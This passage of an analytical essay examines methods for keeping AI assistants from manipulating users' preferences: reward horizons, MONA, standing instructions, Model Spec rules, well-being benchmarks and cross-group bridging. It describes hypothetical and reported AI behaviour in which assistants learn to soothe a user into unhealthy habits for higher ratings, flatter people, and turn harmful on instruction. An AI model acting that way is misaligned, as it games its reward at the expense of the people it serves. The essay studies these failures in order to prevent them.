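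Keeping the divergence from the reference model very small limits the effect on users. If the total over a whole conversation is at most 0.02, no outcome, including a change in what the user wants, can become more than 10 percentage points more likely than with the reference model. But a divergence of 0.5 allows a difference of up to 50 points, and at 2 or more there is no guaranteed limit. Keeping the divergence small enough over months of conversation would leave almost no room for training to improve the model. And if the reference model already manipulates people, staying close to it preserves the manipulation.

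### Rewarding replies or conversations

In the simplest form of training on human judgments, a rater compares two replies to the same message, and the model's reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. This makes the assistant roughly as myopic as a recommender that maximizes the next click. Training doesn't reward it for changing a user now to win approval later, though it still rewards telling people what they want to hear.

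*CollabLLM* shows why developers want to reward a model for the whole conversation. A model rewarded only for its next reply tends to guess what the user meant, while the longer view gives it a reason to ask. But training for long-term reward can also encourage worse behavior. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with the story of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In one version, its developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

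Which strategy gets the higher total rating can depend on the horizon, as some invented ratings show. Encouraging Alice to eat well gets 0.6 every evening. Soothing her gets 0.4 on the first evening, because she came for help with her diet, and 0.8 on each later evening, when she enjoys her fast food without guilt. Encouragement has the higher total over one evening, the strategies tie at 1.2 over two, and soothing is ahead by 7.6 to 6.0 over ten.

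If each evening is a separate conversation and training rewards only the current one, the assistant has no incentive to start soothing Alice. Memory makes a strategy that spans several evenings easier, because the assistant can look up what it has already told her and continue from there. But the incentive comes from the reward. If a company rewards the assistant when users return the next month or renew their subscriptions, the assistant has an incentive to influence Alice across conversations, even if only she remembers them.

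Developers could reward an assistant for planning ahead within a task, but not across its relationship with a user. An assistant that books a trip needs to plan many steps ahead, and its developer can check whether the booking is right without measuring whether the traveller has grown fonder of the assistant. For personal conversations, developers could try MONA's approach, in which an overseer judges each step without seeing how it turned out. A reviewer would read the conversation up to the soothing reply and decide whether it was good advice, without knowing whether Alice was later content. This fails if the reviewer also likes soothing replies. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on tasks such as programming, where the overseer could recognize good work more easily than in a personal conversation.

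The developer could also score later evenings by the wishes Alice would have had if the assistant had not soothed her, roughly as a path-specific objective does. This is feasible with a simulated user, because the developer can reset the profile before each rating. If the unsoothed Alice rates a fast-food evening at 0.2, soothing scores only 2.2 over ten evenings, while encouragement still scores 6.0.

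The method works badly when the user has good reason to change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot then trains in simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Holding a user's preferences fixed in training is reasonable for an assistant that orders dinner, but it would be a poor way to build a therapist or a teacher, whose purpose includes changing how people think.

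Limiting how far into the future training counts rewards is the easiest method in this family to adopt, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's preferences. However, developers would lose some of the benefits of long-horizon training. The limit would also achieve little if the company then released whichever version users liked best, which is roughly how the sycophantic GPT-4o update reached the public.

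### Alice asks for a burger

In the simpler version of the story, the assistant has not tried to influence Alice. She asked it to refuse to order her fast food, and later she asks it to ignore that request and order some. Complying would make her first request worthless, but refusing may mean enforcing a rule that she has good reason to drop.

Kanwal and Tran's review gives some reason to favour the first request. A person's short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments and general values can conflict. People often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one as it comes within reach. Hunger also changes what they want. By this account, the first request expresses a commitment and the second a craving. But people's commitments also change. Alice may have had good news from her doctor, and she would use the same words, "order me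 a burger", in either case.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public document on how its models should behave, now includes a very similar example. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, which covers the revision of 29 October 2026, describes it. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they confirm. If the user is ordering cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask.

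This is a good rule for a mild request. Alice's request was stronger. She asked the assistant to refuse, presumably because she expected to say yes if it only checked with her. If OpenAI applied the same rule to her, she couldn't use the assistant to bind herself. The rule may still be the right default, since she is an adult asking for a legal meal and could order it through another app in a minute.

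A better solution might be for the assistant to ask Alice, when she makes the first request, how long the rule should last and what should cancel it. She might choose a day's delay before a cancellation takes effect, which would outlast most cravings but still let her end the rule if she had really changed her mind. She would then have some control both when she makes the rule and when she later wants to end it.

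Standing instructions help users resist their own impulses. But asking a user to confirm an exception, even after a day's delay, does not protect her from an assistant that has spent weeks soothing her worries, because she would confirm it both immediately and a day later. Standing instructions help against manipulation only if training has not rewarded the assistant for gradually persuading users to abandon them.

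They also depend on memory, which goes out of date. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, with the default update rate of 0.1, the assistant's picture of its user reflects only about 65% of a sudden change in the user's values after ten updates. Until that picture is up to date, an assistant acting for the user will pursue some goals the user has dropped.

People may not notice when an assistant's stored picture of their values stops serving them well. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more the better this picture matches their current values. Use therefore stays high even if both the picture and the person have fallen out of step with a changing society. They call this a trust trap, and it means that heavy use doesn't prove the picture is good for the user.

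Letting people see and correct an assistant's assumptions about their preferences is a partial remedy. The October 2026 *Model Spec*, as reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), gives another example, in which a person asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and allows corrections. This is easy to do and would catch simple errors, but it would not reveal whether the assistant had changed a person's priorities, because that person would consider the new ones accurate.

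The other way to go beyond a person's first reaction is to collect feedback later. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a product has some feature may please the customer at first, but not once the customer finds out. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained on these ratings were more useful to people than models trained on immediate ratings.

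Delayed ratings work well when the user will later find out that the advice was bad. If Alice rated the assistant the next morning, her rating would reflect any ordinary regret. But if the assistant has successfully soothed her, her later rating will be higher than her earlier one, so the delay makes the feedback worse. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. Asking Alice whether the assistant did what she requested in January would be safer than asking whether she is happy with it, because the January request stays fixed.

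### Written rules

The sweets example is part of a wider attempt to describe acceptable influence in words. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An earlier version, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced in February 2025, already included a rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

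According to passages of the new Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what people "really" want is paternalistic. The model should instead consider how someone might respond if they had more information or time to think. For example, it may tell an angry user that they could regret sending an email, but it must not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

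Other rules limit how a model can use personal information to shape its answers. A committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should get the arguments of both sides unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. In Clubic's commercial example, the model should not push a paid subscription on a free user who is short of money and has modest needs.

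CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's revised guidelines to Anthropic's constitution, which guides Claude's behaviour. The 2026 edition of the constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and discourages Claude from fostering engagement that isn't in the person's interest. As a test for manipulation, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

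Neither document settles which version of Alice should do the reflecting. Anthropic's disclosure test handles soothing better, because an assistant could hardly tell Alice that it had calmed her down to get higher ratings. But a model's explanation of its own habits may be wrong. If training rewarded soothing replies, the model might sincerely describe them as kindness.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new OpenAI examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. The chocolate fondant example is a fair illustration, since almost nobody would want an assistant to forbid one dessert. In a harder example, the user would ask the model in advance to ignore their later confirmation.

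Rules also have to change behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. In its own tests against an earlier version of the text, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures are averages over the whole document, so a model could score well and still handle personal influence badly. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and how their models behave.

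AI assistants are getting better at the narrower skill of following a standing instruction. GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of especially hard prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, according to TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change of plans* (2026). An instruction like Alice's is simpler than those prompts, but the assistant would have to keep applying it for months, even when Alice's later requests conflicted with it.

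### Time well spent with an assistant

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and notes that less time in ChatGPT often means the product worked. This aim suits assistants better than feeds, since people usually open an assistant with a task in mind. Sometimes the developer can check whether the task was done, for example by running the code the assistant wrote.

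But a lonely person who wants company has no task to finish, and influence matters most in these conversations. OpenAI also checks whether people return every day, week or month, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. In the month-long experiment by Shi and colleagues, however, daily personal conversations made people more likely to choose an AI for personal talk. A company that counted visits would have recorded any extra use as success, whether people had found something useful or had become less interested in confiding in friends.

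In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders during long sessions. Users see a pop-up question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The statement gives no figures on how many people stop or are glad they did. The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change the assistant's replies or the reward for them. It would be easy to test by showing it to a random half of users and asking both halves a month later how they feel about their use.

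OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would handle important personal decisions differently. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, it should ask questions and help them weigh the options instead of answering. This prevents the most direct kind of influence, but Rahman and colleagues had given their assistants nearly the same instruction, and people's values still shifted, at least for a while.

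Several groups have built tests for such behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, scores assistants on six habits, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score alone would have hidden the result most relevant to preference manipulation. *HumaneBench* (2025) tests whether models put users' well-being first. Most of the models tested became actively harmful when given a simple instruction to disregard users' well-being.

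These benchmarks are useful for comparing models before release. They grade replies, often with another language model as the judge, and a judge that misclassifies validation as support will give the wrong replies high scores. They also can't measure how a reply affects a person.

Some outcome data are public. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported that in the 28-day experiment Shi and colleagues analysed, participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a required minimum, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or whether the company's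 changes have reduced it.

### Replies that opponents both accept

For public questions, developers can reward text that people on different sides approve of. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

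1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose one.
4. Members criticize the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version.

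Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. The advantage over human mediators is modest, but a system like this could run thousands of discussions at once. The system also gave weight to minority criticisms when revising its statements, instead of just restating the majority's view.

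Bakker and others then brought similar ideas to Community Notes. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine existing notes on a post into new candidates. Another model predicted how contributors with different views would rate each candidate, and a scoring rule chose the winner. People preferred the result to the best existing note 75% of the time. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Haiwen Li and colleagues proposed using contributors' ratings to train the models that write notes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

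This is a better reward than one person's thumbs-up, because the writer can't do well by flattering one side. Results vary widely among the AI writers that X has since admitted. The R Street Institute found that the seven most productive AI accounts all had success rates above 86% among notes that reached a verdict. Two others had rates of 32% and 46%, below the human average of 68.5%. Most operators haven't disclosed their methods, so we can't tell from these figures how much training on ratings helps.

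Developers can also use group approval for ordinary replies. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, learns separate reward models for groups with different preferences and trains the assistant to raise the reward of the least satisfied group. In their tests, this helped minority groups considerably without making the majority worse off.

Ranking answers by approval from the less satisfied side can favour bland ones. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to raise the minimum wage. If it says the subject is complicated and reasonable people disagree, 60% of people on each side approve. If it explains what research has found about wages and jobs, 80% of the left and 55% of the right approve. The first answer ranks higher because 60% is more than 55%, although the second would teach the reader more. Asking raters whether they learned something, instead of whether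 they approve, might correct some of this.

Cross-group approval also doesn't prevent flattery that everyone enjoys. People on the left and the right both like to hear that their questions are excellent, so a model can earn reward from both sides by saying so. The Community Notes algorithm has the same weakness when a myth spreads on both sides.

It is even less useful for private choices. Whether Democrats and Republicans would both approve of Alice eating a burger has no bearing on whether she should. Strangers rating the reply would also need to know about her health, which she may not want to share, and they would be substituting their judgment for hers.

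The idea makes more sense if the two sides are the same person at different times. An assistant could look for replies that both the Alice who made the rule and the Alice who wants the burger would accept, such as the delay she agreed to in advance. This resembles the ParetoUD rule, which gives every possible version of the user a veto. Like that rule, it allows very few replies when the two Alices really disagree.

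| Method | Assistant version | Built or tried | Main weakness | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize shifts | Before-and-after questions to simulated or real users | Simulated-user training for satisfaction; month-long surveys | Simulators predict changes of mind poorly; results depend on the baseline | Good for checking releases, poor for training |
| Remove incentives | No reward for a user's later approval | Single-reply training; MONA on programming and other tasks | Flattery still pays at once; lost foresight | Fairly good |
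| Stated and endorsed preferences | Standing instructions, visible memory, delayed ratings | OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules; hindsight training | Fails once the assistant has changed the user's mind | Good against impulse, weaker against manipulation |
| Time well spent | Task completion, break reminders, well-being tests | ChatGPT reminders; benchmarks | Little public evidence on outcomes | Good for tasks, unproven for companionship |
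| Bridging | Reward for approval across groups | Habermas Machine; AI-written notes | Bland answers; shared tastes for flattery | Good for public questions, poor for private ones |
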